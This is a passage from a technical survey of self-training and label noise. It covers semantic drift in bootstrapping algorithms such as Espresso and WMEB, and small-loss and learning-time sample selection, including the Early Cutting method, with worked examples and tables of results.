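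Haffari and Sarkar (2012), in *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm*, corrected a mistake in part of the analysis of K. The variant closest to Yarowsky's original chooses a label by averaging the probabilities from the different clues, whereas minimising K amounts to multiplying them. The two methods can therefore choose different labels. If three clues give label A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and B is the only other label, averaging favours A (0.60 against 0.40) but multiplying favours B (0.0099 against 0.0081). Haffari and Sarkar showed that this variant instead minimises a measure based on squared differences. Abney's result for H does not depend on the faulty step.

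They also analysed a simpler loop that links each sentence to every clue it contains. Each clue takes the most common label among its sentences, then each sentence takes the most common label among its clues, and these two steps repeat. Every label change reduces the number of mismatches, or links joining two different labels, by at least one, so the loop must stop once no single change would reduce it further. It can stop with a large block of sentences sharing the same wrong label, because correcting them one at a time would create mismatches with the rest of the block. Language models that train on their own majority answers have a similar problem. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that this training increasingly rewards agreement even when the answer is wrong.

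### How the starting examples lose their influence

Shared errors can be present from the beginning, as with "grew up in", but semantic drift can also cause errors in a loop that starts with correct examples. *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms* (Komachi, Kudo and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that collects the names of tourist sites from the web, starting with "Geneva" and "Bali". The program would eventually learn general words such as "pictures" and "photos", which occur near these names but also near many others, and would then add "Britney Spears" to its list.

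They analysed Espresso, an algorithm that scores names and phrases by each other. A phrase scores highly if it occurs with high-scoring names, and a name scores highly if it occurs with high-scoring phrases. Let M be a table with a row for each phrase and a column for each name, whose entries measure how strongly the two are associated. Let i be the list of name scores, p the list of phrase scores, and |I| and |P| the numbers of names and phrases. One round computes

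p = M i / |I|, then i = Mᵀ p / |P|,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that each round multiplies the name scores by the same matrix, A = MᵀM / (|I||P|). If i₀ marks the seeds, the names the program starts with, then after n rounds

iₙ = Aⁿ i₀.

An eigenvector of A is a list of scores that A only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Because A is symmetric, any starting list can be written as a sum of eigenvectors, i₀ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, and n rounds turn it into

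iₙ = c₁λ₁ⁿv₁ + c₂λ₂ⁿv₂ + ….

Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue. Relative to the first term, every other term shrinks by a factor of λₖ/λ₁ per round, so in the end only v₁, the principal eigenvector, affects the ranking. The seeds determine the numbers c₁, c₂ and so on, but c₁ only scales the scores, so the final ranking is the same for all seeds.

An invented table with two phrases and four names is enough to show this:

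| | Geneva | Bali | Britney Spears | kittens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hotels in" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "pictures of" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving out the division by |I||P|, which does not affect the ranking, the rows of MᵀM are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). With Geneva as the only seed, the scores develop as follows:

| Round | Geneva | Bali | Britney Spears | kittens |
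|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Final proportions | 1 | 2.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Britney Spears overtakes Geneva in the fourth round. Starting from "kittens" instead gives 20, 55, 35 and 35 after four rounds, already close to the same proportions. The two non-zero eigenvalues are 3.62 and 1.38, so the seed's influence falls to about 38% of its previous level each round. Bali connects the two groups because it occurs with both phrases. Without such a link, none of Geneva's score could have reached Britney Spears.

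The proof assumes that chains of shared phrases connect all the names (in mathematical terms, that A is irreducible). It also assumes that the algorithm carries every name over to the next round, replaces the old scores instead of adding to them, and runs until the scores settle. It therefore doesn't cover the real Espresso, which passes on only the best names and phrases, or ARNOR, which adds a few phrases per round and stops after about five rounds.

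Komachi and colleagues tested how much these differences matter using 394 occurrences of the word "bank" that people had marked with the correct sense. For each test sentence, they ran the algorithm with that sentence as the only seed, then assigned the most common sense among the highest-scoring training sentences. After nine rounds, the simplified algorithm chose the most frequent sense, the bank of a river, whichever sentence it had started from. A version that kept only the best-scoring sentences and clues, as Espresso does, drifted less, but its overall accuracy still began to fall after the seventh round.

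They proposed two replacements for the loop, both borrowed from methods for analysing links between web pages. The von Neumann kernel adds up the results of all rounds but gives later rounds less weight. With A now standing for MᵀM, it is

A + βA² + β²A³ + … = A(I − βA)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and β must be smaller than 1/λ₁. A small β keeps the scores close to the seeds, and a large one brings the drift back. In the table of four names, β = 0.1 gives Geneva 1.27, Bali 1.45 and the other two 0.18 each, so Geneva stays well ahead of Britney Spears.

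The regularised Laplacian also reduces the influence of names that occur with very general phrases. It replaces A with −L, giving (I + βL)⁻¹, where L = D − A and D is a diagonal matrix containing the row totals of A. With β = 1, the four scores become 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the ambiguous name Bali no longer outranks the seed. In the experiments, this method was much less sensitive to the choice of β.

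The percentages of "bank" sentences that each method classified correctly were:

| Method | Most frequent sense | Other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Espresso | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Filtered Espresso, run until it settled | 100.0 | 30.2 |
| Filtered Espresso, stopped after seven rounds | 94.4 | 67.4 |
| Von Neumann kernel | 92.1 | 65.1 |
| Regularised Laplacian | 92.1 | 62.8 |

Stopping early worked about as well as the new kernel methods, but Komachi and colleagues chose the best round by looking at the results, which a user without marked sentences could not do. Over all the nouns in the same collection, filtered Espresso classified 66.5% correctly when stopped at the best round and 46.9% when it ran to the end. The kernels reached 67.2% and 67.1%. The full run did worse than always choosing the most frequent sense, which ignores context and would have scored 54.5%. The principal eigenvector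 depends on how M weights the associations, and it need not correspond to the most common meaning.

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, found a related effect in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Each round takes new inputs, labels them with the previous model and fits a new model to those labels. Suppose there are p features and n examples per round, with p larger than n, and let τ = p/n − 1. For a pattern along which the inputs vary with strength s, the share that remains in the model after t rounds is, on average,

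(s / (s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹.

With twice as many features as examples, a model keeps about 65% of a pattern of strength 25 after ten rounds, but only 0.4% of a pattern of strength 1.5. Random noise from the original labels also fades quickly. The total error can therefore fall at first, while the model loses mostly noise, and rise later, when it loses mostly real patterns. Wu and colleagues saw the same fall and rise when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with moderate label noise. With more noise, the improvement lasted longer.

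Their theory assumes that the original errors are independent. An error shared by many similar examples would act like part of the real pattern, and a strong pattern of errors would outlast weaker but correct patterns. If there are at least as many examples as features, each new model is identical to the previous one, so repeated training removes neither noise nor patterns.

### Semantic drift in growing word lists

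Drift is easiest to measure when a program collects words of one kind and people can check each one. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, collected terms for ten biomedical categories, such as cells, drugs and tumours, from about 16 million abstracts. The program started each category with five seed terms and added five more in each of 200 rounds. Two experts judged whether the terms were correct.

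The team first tested how much the choice of seeds mattered, using two algorithms called BASILISK and WMEB. They drew ten random sets of seeds from terms that the experts had already judged correct, and compared the results with those from seeds that the experts had picked by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct terms among the first 100, averaged over the ten categories:

| Algorithm | Hand-picked seeds | Random seeds, average | Worst set | Best set |
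|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASILISK | 80.5 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 78.8 |
| WMEB | 88.1 | 87.1 | 79.3 | 93.5 |

All the seeds were correct, yet the best and worst sets differed by 20 points for BASILISK and 14 for WMEB. Runs with different seeds shared an average of 18% of their first 100 terms for BASILISK and 44% for WMEB. Seeds that worked well for one algorithm did not reliably work well for the other (R² = 0.13). Earlier studies had usually compared algorithms on a single set of seeds, so some of their rankings may have been due to luck.

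The seeds clearly make a difference here, although in Komachi and colleagues' proof they eventually make none. This is probably because these algorithms add only a few terms per round and never remove them. The early additions influence which phrases the algorithm uses next, and those phrases lead to further terms. The first 100 terms also come from only about 20 rounds, which may be too few for the seeds to lose their influence.

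Accuracy fell as the lists grew. With hand-picked seeds, 90.3% of WMEB's first 200 terms were correct, compared with 82.3% of terms 401–600 and 62.0% of terms 801–1,000. McIntosh and Curran suspected that a new term was a sign of drift if it resembled recent additions more than early ones. They measured this by comparing the contexts in which terms occur:

drift = average similarity to the first n terms / average similarity to the last m terms.

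A low value means that the term fits only the recent part of the list. They rejected terms with a value below 0.2. When they applied this rule to the finished list, with n = 100 and m = 5, the accuracy of terms 801–1,000 was practically unchanged at 62.1%. When they applied it during the rounds, accuracy rose to 79.3%. For gene and protein mutations, one of the categories that had drifted most, accuracy rose from 33% to 92%.

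This comparison is good evidence of feedback between rounds. A wrong term adds more than one error to the list because it leads the program to phrases that bring in other wrong terms, which remain even if the first is later removed. With random seeds, the rule helped earlier in the list, raising the average accuracy of terms 401–600 from 66.8% to 73.1%, while with hand-picked seeds it stayed at about 82%.

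To use the variation between seeds, the team also drew 50 random sets of seeds from WMEB's first list. They ran the algorithm with each set and ranked terms mainly by how many of the new lists contained them. This raised the accuracy of terms 801–1,000 from 62.0% to 72.1%. The same procedure lowered BASILISK's accuracy from 58.3% to 49.6%, probably because its seeds came from a first list with more errors.

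### Growing several categories together

Drift often leads into a neighbouring category. A list of women's names may pick up "Iris" and "Rose" and then continue with flowers. One remedy is to grow both lists at once and allow each word to belong to only one of them. *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (Murphy and Curran, 2007) describes an algorithm that applies this rule to words and to the contexts around them. In each round, the algorithm finds contexts that occur often with each category's current words and discards any context selected for two categories. It adds the best remaining contexts to each category, uses them to find new words, and applies the same rule to those words. A word or context added to one category is no longer available to the others.

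In the 710-sentence example, a second category for places where people lived might start with the phrase "lived in". If this category added "grew up in" first, the place-of-birth category could no longer use "grew up in". If both categories selected the phrase in the same round, neither could use it, and 210 wrong labels would lose their support. This only works if someone has thought to include the second category.

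The rule assumes that each word has one meaning and each context points to one category. Murphy and Curran call this "clearly false", since "French", for example, is both a nationality and a language. The algorithm therefore discards many valid words and contexts. The loss matters less when there is a great deal of text, and they had about a trillion words from the web.

Accuracy depended strongly on the category. The team collected common nouns for 25 categories from the dictionary database WordNet, starting with five hand-picked seeds each. Among the first 50 words, 92% were correct for animals and 96% for food, but only 12% for cognition and 20% for objects. Words for animals and foods appear in distinctive contexts, while words for mental activity appear almost anywhere. When the team chose seeds by frequency alone, average accuracy also rose with the number of seeds, from 22% with five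 per category to 59% with 100.

Unwanted categories can be useful as boundaries for the wanted ones. For proper names, Murphy and Curran added "stop classes", extra categories meant to capture words that had caused drift before. This raised accuracy from 69% to 75%, averaged over ten random orderings of the categories, and the order had little effect.

However, choosing good boundaries is hard. McIntosh (2010), in *Unsupervised discovery of negative categories in lexicon bootstrapping*, tested WMEB and its drift rule with two sets of extra categories, each designed by a different expert. Averaged over the same ten biomedical categories, accuracy for the first 1,000 terms was 68.6% with no extra categories, 82.8% with the first expert's set and 77.8% with the second's. The first set raised accuracy for signs and symptoms from 27.9% to 76.5%, but the second lowered accuracy for tumours from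 39.5% to 16.3%. In related work, an expert spent about 15 days finding suitable categories and seeds, partly by running the program and seeing where it drifted.

McIntosh then automated this search. The program saved the terms that the drift rule rejected, looked for groups of similar terms among them, and used each group to start a new competing category. It found groups for animals, body parts and people, much as the experts had. Accuracy rose to 74.0%, but the new categories could help only once the program had found them, which was often late in the run. When McIntosh restarted the program with the new categories included from the first round, accuracy reached 81.4%, close to the better expert's result.

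## Selecting by small loss, and how wrong labels pass the test

Photographs have no phrases to count, so most selection loops for images use the model's loss instead. For an example x with given label y, the usual cross-entropy loss is

ℓ = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.61. Anyone who applies the small-loss rule has to decide how low ℓ must be, and when in training to measure it.

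### Three scoring rules

The simplest version ranks all n examples by loss and, if a share ε of the labels is wrong, keeps the (1 − ε)·n examples with the lowest loss. For 50,000 images with 40% wrong labels, it keeps 30,000. The user has to estimate ε. If the estimate is exact, selection precision and coverage are equal, because every wrong label that gets in takes the place of a correct one. Moving the cut-off trades one for the other. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* that a strict cut-off misses correctly labelled images that are hard to learn, while a loose one lets in wrong labels.

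A second version lets the losses themselves determine the cut-off. It assumes that they come from two overlapping bell curves, a low one for correct labels and a high one for wrong labels. DivideMix, a well-known method from 2020, uses a two-part mixture of this kind. The program fits the mean μ, the standard deviation σ and the share π of each curve to the observed losses. If N(ℓ; μ, σ) is the height of a bell curve at ℓ, the probability that an example belongs to the low curve is

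w = π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) / [π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂N(ℓ; μ₂, σ₂)],

and the loop keeps the example if w exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Suppose 60% of the examples belong to a curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, and 40% to one with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.6. A loss of 0.8 then gives w = 0.59 and a loss of 0.9 gives w = 0.21, so the cut-off lies between them. Nobody has to supply ε, but the fit only finds a low group and a high group. That the low group has the correct labels is an assumption.

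Loss measured at a single moment also fluctuates, so some methods record when the model first learns each example. *Late Stopping* (2023) counts the passes through the data, or epochs, until the model has predicted the given label several times in a row. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, require two predictions in a row. If ŷᵗ is the model's prediction after epoch t, the learning time is

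LT = min{t : ŷᵗ⁻¹ = ŷᵗ = y}.

If the given label is "worm" and the predictions are snake, worm, snake, worm, worm, the learning time is 5. The loop keeps the examples with the shortest learning times. The formula uses the given label whether or not it is correct, so an example with a wrong label can also have a short learning time.

Yuan and colleagues compared selection by small loss with selection by learning time on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, keeping 60% of the training images each time. Under symmetric noise, where errors are scattered regardless of the image, 10.4% of the labels selected by small loss were wrong, compared with 4.6% for learning time. When the errors depended on the image (instance-dependent noise), small loss did slightly better, with 11.1% wrong labels compared with 12.5% for learning time.

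### When a low loss indicates a true label

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, derived a condition under which the small-loss rule is right. Let Tᵢⱼ be the probability that an example whose true class is i has the given label j. They assume this probability is the same for every example of class i, whatever the example looks like.

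Consider a model that minimises the expected cross-entropy loss on unlimited data of this kind. For an example of true class i, it assigns probability Tᵢⱼ to label j, because those are the frequencies in the data. Now take two examples with the same given label j. For one of them the label is true, and its loss is −log Tⱼⱼ. The other really belongs to class i, and its loss is −log Tᵢⱼ. The correct label has the lower loss exactly when

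Tⱼⱼ > Tᵢⱼ.

Gui and colleagues use a somewhat stricter condition. Each Tᵢᵢ must be larger than every other entry in its row and column of the table T. The row part makes the true class the model's top prediction, and the column part puts the losses in the right order.

A real network only approximates this ideal model. Gui and colleagues proved that the order survives if none of the network's probabilities is off by as much as half the gap, (Tⱼⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)/2. With ten classes and the same error rate in each, the figures are:

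| Errors | Loss of a correct label | Loss of a wrong label | Tolerated deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, scattered over nine classes | 0.51 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| 40%, all to one class | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 60%, all to one class | 0.92 | 0.51 | none |

The margin narrows as errors become more concentrated, and once concentrated errors outnumber the correct labels, the rule selects the wrong ones. Consistent with this, Gui and colleagues found wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with lower losses than correct ones when half or more of a class had the same wrong label. They also varied the amount of training data, reasoning that more data brings a network closer to the ideal. With scattered errors, selection precision rose from 90.8% with a quarter of the training set to 95.5% with all of it.

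The proof compares only examples with the same given label. Comparisons between labels can go wrong even if the condition holds. Suppose 40% of lizards keep their label while the rest scatter over many classes, and 45% of snakes become "worm". A correctly labelled lizard has a loss of 0.92, and a snake labelled "worm" has a loss of 0.80, so a single ranking puts the snake first. Gui and colleagues therefore rank each given label separately, using the average loss over all epochs. For a label with error rate η, they keep the share

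max{1 − (1 + β)η, (1 − β)(1 − η)}, with β = 0.2.

At η = 0.4 this is 52%, a little below the 60% of labels that are correct. A further limit keeps the class proportions in the selected set close to the true ones.

Separate ranking helped where some classes had many errors and others had none. On CIFAR-10 images with errors such as "truck" to "automobile" and "cat" to "dog", it raised selection precision from 92.0% to 95.0% at the 40% setting, with the same number of images selected. With evenly scattered errors it made almost no difference. When 40% of the images in each class were given the next class's label, precision was 84.7% on CIFAR-10 and 69.7% on CIFAR-100. The condition holds in both cases, but by so narrow a margin that a real network often gets the order wrong.

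Gui and colleagues left instance-dependent noise to future work. Their ideal model also never memorises individual labels, because it has unlimited data. A real network eventually memorises them, and a second analysis examines when this happens.

### Two stages of training

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that the small-loss rule can separate correct from wrong labels perfectly at one point in the training of a small network. The network has two layers, and only the first is trained. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two parts: a signal, which is a fixed pattern μ multiplied by the true class, and a random background ξ, which is different for every example. Each given label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half.

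The network can lower its loss by learning the signal or by memorising backgrounds. Let γ measure how strongly it has learned the signal, and ρᵢ how strongly it has memorised the background of example i together with its given label. Averaged over the network's units, and leaving out small terms, its score in favour of the given label is

γ + ρᵢ if the label is correct, and ρᵢ − γ if it is wrong.

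The minus sign is there because the signal for a wrong label points to the other class. The loss for a score m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which equals log 2, or about 0.69, when m is zero.

In the first stage, correctly labelled examples increase γ and wrongly labelled ones, which are fewer, decrease it. Each ρᵢ grows only through its own example, so γ stays larger than every ρᵢ. For example, with γ = 1.0 and ρᵢ = 0.4, a correct label has a score of 1.4 and a loss of 0.22, and a wrong one has a score of −0.6 and a loss of 1.04. At the end of this stage, the loss is at most log 2 for every correct label and at least log 2 for every wrong one.

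In the second stage, the correct examples already fit well and have little further influence. The wrong ones still have high losses, so they dominate training and their ρᵢ keeps growing. When ρᵢ reaches 3 and γ is 2, the wrong label has a loss of 0.31, and a cut-off at log 2 would accept it. By the time the training loss has nearly vanished, this has happened to a fixed share of the wrong labels. If new examples contain backgrounds from the training set, the error on them is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' error rates.

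The proof requires, among other conditions, that the number of dimensions d be larger than roughly n², where n is the number of training examples, so that the backgrounds hardly overlap. The quantity n·‖μ‖²/(σ²d) must also stay near a constant as n grows, where σ² is the variance of the background in each dimension. Since σ²d is the typical squared length of one background, the signal from all n examples together is then about as strong as the background of a single example.

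Experiments showed both stages. In one, a standard image network was trained to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. The share of wrong labels it reproduced fell at first, then rose to 100%. A method for finding influential pixels highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and mostly background clutter at epochs 81 and 121. In practice nobody can calculate when the first stage ends, but the point of highest validation accuracy is a reasonable substitute.

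The analysis covers only random errors. Each background is new, so nothing connects one wrong label with another, and the network has to memorise the wrong labels one at a time. If many wrong labels came with the same background, that background would act as a second signal. All the examples containing it would push the network in the same direction, and the network could learn the error in the first stage.

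### A wrong majority inside a good class

A condition that holds for a class as a whole can fail for part of it. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of examples apart, and 70% of them have the same wrong label while 30% have the true one. This was the situation with "grew up in" in the 710-sentence example. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the data, assigns 0.7 to the wrong label and 0.3 to the true one. The losses are

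−log 0.7 = 0.36 for the wrong label and −log 0.3 = 1.20 for the true label.

Take 1,000 photographs of airplanes, 100 of them showing an airplane above the sea. These numbers are invented:

| Airplanes | Given label | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other airplanes | airplane | 810 | 0.11 |
| Other airplanes | scattered over nine other classes | 90 | 4.50 |
| Above the sea | ship | 70 | 0.36 |
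| Above the sea | airplane | 30 | 1.20 |

Over the whole class, 84% of the labels are correct and only 8% say "ship", so the class easily meets its part of Gui and colleagues' condition. But no single cut-off can accept the 30 correct labels for airplanes above the sea and reject the 70 wrong ones. Keeping the 840 examples with the lowest losses selects 810 ordinary airplanes and 30 of those wrongly labelled "ship". A cut-off at log 2 keeps 880 examples, with a selection precision of 92% and a coverage of 96%. Despite these good figures, the selected set contains 70 airplanes above the sea labelled "ship" and none labelled "airplane".

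Selecting examples by how early the model learns them gives the same result. The wrong labels count as learned as soon as the model settles on "ship" for the whole group, but the correct ones count only if the model memorises them later. Averaging the loss over many epochs doesn't help either, because the wrong labels' loss of 0.36 persists from epoch to epoch.

Ranking the examples within each given label separately might help, since a typical real ship may have a loss of about 0.11 and would rank ahead of an airplane labelled "ship". But if an unusual type of ship is labelled correctly only 60% of the time, its correct labels have a loss of 0.51, and the mislabelled airplanes still rank ahead of them.

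A wrong label can have a lower loss than the true one even when less than half the group has it. If 40% of a group have one wrong label, 35% have the true one and the rest have various others, the loss is 0.92 for the wrong label and 1.05 for the true one. In a related case, called subclass-dominant noise, wrong labels predominate in at least one part of a class.

### Mislabelled easy examples

Yuan and colleagues tested whether errors of this kind do much damage. They added 40% synthetic instance-dependent noise to the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which left 30,000 correct labels and 20,000 wrong ones. They trained a network on all the images and recorded each one's learning time. They then sorted the 20,000 wrongly labelled images by learning time, divided them into five groups of 4,000, and added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labelled images.

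This gave five training sets that differed only in which wrong labels they contained. Each had the same correct examples and 4,000 wrong labels out of 34,000, or about 12%. The team trained new networks from scratch on each set. Accuracy on clean test images was lowest for the set with the wrong labels that the first network had learned earliest. The wrong labels it had learned last reduced accuracy much less. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. The team called the early-learned errors "mislabelled easy examples".

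They also estimated the harm per image with influence functions, which approximate how much a single training example raises or lowers the loss on clean validation data. A positive score means that the example is harmful:

| Images | Mean influence | Median influence |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 wrong labels learned | 4.96 | 4.48 |
| Last 4,000 wrong labels learned | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| First 4,000 correct labels learned | −2.22 | −1.89 |

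By this estimate, an error learned early does about 1.6 times as much harm on average as one learned late. Late errors still do substantial harm, so the overall noise rate matters too.

A likely reason is that errors learned early follow a pattern. A network that has learned to associate water with ships from wrongly labelled airplanes will also label new airplanes above water as ships. It learns an error that fits no pattern later, by memorising that one image, which affects few others. The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because groups sorted by learning time may also differ in other ways, such as which classes they confuse.

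To see where these images lie from the network's point of view, Yuan and colleagues used its internal features, the list of numbers it computes for an image just before the final classification. They measured the distance from each wrongly labelled image to the centre of its given class and to the centre of its true class, and divided one by the other:

r = distance to the centre of the wrong class / distance to the centre of the true class.

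A ratio below 1 means that the image lies closer to the wrong class. The measurement used 20% instance-dependent noise and a network early in training, after ten epochs. Of the mislabelled easy examples, 53.8% were closer to the wrong class, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled images. The median ratios were 0.83 and 3.92, respectively. One example is an airplane in front of a large area of sea, labelled "ship". Another is a CIFAR-100 image with a mostly orange background, labelled "orange".

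These distances follow partly from how the easy examples were defined. The network that supplied the features had already learned to predict their wrong labels, and an image it classifies as a ship will tend to lie near other ships. A further experiment depends less on that network. The team trained a second network on the 30,000 correct examples alone, then continued the training with each of the five groups added. The errors that the original network had learned earliest were again the quickest to learn. Since the second network started from correct labels only, the images themselves must have something in common with the wrong class.

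In slides on this work, Yuan and colleagues call selecting clean data by early learning "a flawed strategy". That seems too strong as a general claim, since fewer than 5% of the selected labels were wrong under symmetric noise, and their own remedy starts from this kind of selection.

### Early Cutting

The remedy, Early Cutting, uses a later version of the network to check the choices of the early one. This is unusual, because most methods consider the early network more reliable. In each round the steps are:

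1. Early selection: train on the noisy data and select the examples with the shortest learning times.
2. Later model: take the network from the point where it begins to overfit, meaning that further training no longer improves its accuracy on held-out data.
3. Measurement: for every selected example, compute the loss ℓ on the given label, the confidence c and the sensitivity g.
4. Removal: drop the examples with a high ℓ, a high c and a low g.
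5. Retraining: train on what remains.

The confidence c is the highest probability the later network assigns to any label. A high loss together with a high confidence means that the network is sure of a different label. If it gives "airplane" 0.95 and the given label "ship" 0.01, then c is 0.95 and ℓ is 4.61. The sensitivity is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image,

g = ‖∂ℓ/∂x‖,

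which measures how quickly the loss changes when the pixels change slightly. Yuan and colleagues added it because some correct but difficult images can also combine a high loss with a high confidence. A low g means that the later network's disagreement with the label doesn't hinge on small details of the image.

The cut-offs are relative. An example has to be among the 10% with the highest loss, the 20% with the highest confidence and the 20% with the lowest sensitivity. All three must apply, so the filter removes few images. In the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, the results were:

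| Type of noise | Accuracy, small loss | Accuracy, learning time | Accuracy with Early Cutting | Images removed | Of these, wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 83.01 | 89.39 | 89.66 | 98 | 56.12% |
| To similar classes | 83.79 | 84.28 | 84.85 | 191 | 95.29% |
| Each class to one other | 84.16 | 84.71 | 85.88 | 161 | 45.96% |
| Instance-dependent | 82.87 | 83.12 | 84.31 | 300 | 91.33% |

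With instance-dependent noise, the filter removed 274 wrong labels and 26 correct ones from a selected set of nearly 30,000. When the errors in each class involved only one other class, it removed more correct labels (87) than wrong ones (74). Yuan and colleagues argue that losing correct examples at this stage does little harm, because images that a network learns early tend to have many near-duplicates in the training set.

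The filter also leaves most of the wrong labels in the selected set. With instance-dependent noise, it removed 274 of roughly 3,500 wrong labels, fewer than one in ten, and their share of the set fell only from 12.52% to 12.06%. Accuracy still rose by 1.2 points, which suggests, as Yuan and colleagues argue, that the removed labels were unusually harmful.

The figures don't fit that interpretation perfectly. Under symmetric noise, more than half of the 98 removed images had wrong labels, yet the noise in the selected set rose from 4.57% to 4.94%. Removing those images could only have lowered the noise, so the two sets must have differed in other ways, perhaps because they came from separate training runs. The gains also don't consistently increase with the number of wrong labels removed. One row of the table shows a gain of 1.17 points with 74 wrong labels removed, while another shows a gain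 of 0.57 points with 182 removed.

### Results and costs

The complete method repeats the selection and the cutting for three rounds. The next table compares its percentage accuracy with that of ordinary training, *Late Stopping*, and RLM, which selects examples by a more robust estimate of the loss. "Human labels" are those that Wei and colleagues collected from crowd workers.

| Data | Ordinary training | Late Stopping | RLM | Early Cutting |
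|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% instance-dependent | 82.8 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent | 51.6 | 61.7 | 67.3 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10, noisiest human labels | 80.0 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 54.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 66.5 |
| WebVision, 50 classes of web images | 67.3 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| ImageNet, 40% symmetric | 68.0 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 73.3 |

Early Cutting beat the next best method by one to three points in most comparisons, but by eight points on CIFAR-100 with human labels. This is the most encouraging result in the table because real people made those labeling errors. However, the complete method also includes repeated selection and retraining, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the filter.

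An ablation study, which removes one component at a time, gives a rough idea of what the filter contributes:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete filter | 84.57 |
| Without the loss criterion | 82.36 |
| Without the confidence criterion | 84.10 |
| Without the sensitivity criterion | 84.07 |
| Without limiting the search to the earliest-learned examples | 84.12 |
| No filter | 83.12 |

Without the loss criterion, the filter removes examples on which the later network is confident and stable, whether or not the network disagrees with the label, and this is worse than removing nothing. The other components contribute about half a point each, but these differences may be partly chance. The accuracy without a filter is the same as in the earlier comparison under instance-dependent noise, so the setting was probably the same too, yet the complete filter scored 84.31 there, a quarter of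 a point less than here.

The cut-offs seem to need little tuning. When Yuan and colleagues varied them from four times stricter to four times looser, accuracy changed by less than one point. But they ran this test with symmetric noise, where the filter is least needed. With the same settings, Early Cutting also beat *Late Stopping* by 2.5 points with a different kind of network on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

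On CIFAR-100, the filter took about 0.1 of the 15.3 hours of computing time, and the repeated training took the rest. A version with a single round of selection took about nine hours and scored 69.5% instead of 69.9%. RLM took four hours and scored 67.3%.

Training on the images that selection had discarded produced larger gains. When the team kept them as unlabelled data and used MixMatch, in which the network predicts the missing labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise rose from 90.7% to 95.5%. RLM combined with MixMatch reached 94.8%, so the choice of filter mattered much less in that comparison.

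### If the later model has learned the error too

Early Cutting can remove a wrong label only if the later network contradicts it. That happens when the early network relied on a crude feature and the later one has learned a finer distinction. Suppose a training set contains 900 images with a lot of water in them, 800 of ships and 100 of airplanes, and every ship has the label "ship". An early network might notice only the water and treat all 900 alike. A later one might tell the airplanes from the ships, without telling the individual airplanes apart. If both are calibrated, an airplane wrongly labelled "ship" has these losses:

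| | 20 of 100 airplanes labelled "ship" | 70 of 100 airplanes labelled "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Later network | 1.61 | 0.36 |

The early network fits the wrong label in both cases. With 20 wrong labels, the later network gives "airplane" a probability of 0.8, which contradicts the wrong label, so Early Cutting can detect the error. With 70, the later network has learned to classify airplanes above water as ships, so the loss stays low and Early Cutting keeps all 70 labels. Better features don't help if the wrong label is still the most common one among images with those features.

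The stopping point matters for the same reason. If training stops too early, the network may still depend on the water. If it runs too long, the network memorises the labels and its predictions match all of them, including the wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues set aside 10% of the noisy training data for validation, so shared errors can also affect when training stops.

It isn't clear how many of the remaining errors in their experiments were of this type. After cutting, about 12% of the selected labels were still wrong under instance-dependent noise. The later network may have agreed with some of these labels, and it may have disagreed with others without meeting all three cut-offs, which limit removals to 10% of the set however many errors there are.

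The filter can also remove correctly labelled examples. Once all the airplanes above the sea in the selected set are labelled "ship", the next network will predict "ship" for such images with more confidence. If one of the 30 correctly labelled images is selected later, its label "airplane" will have a high loss, the network will predict another label with high confidence, and small changes to the image may have little effect. Early Cutting would then remove it as a mislabelled easy example.

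## Why rare but correct examples are left out

The 30 correctly labelled airplanes above the sea are hard clean examples, meaning that a model has a high loss on them despite their correct labels. Their loss is high because similar images are mislabelled. An example can also have a high loss because few others resemble it, even if all the labels around it are correct.

### How rarity raises the loss

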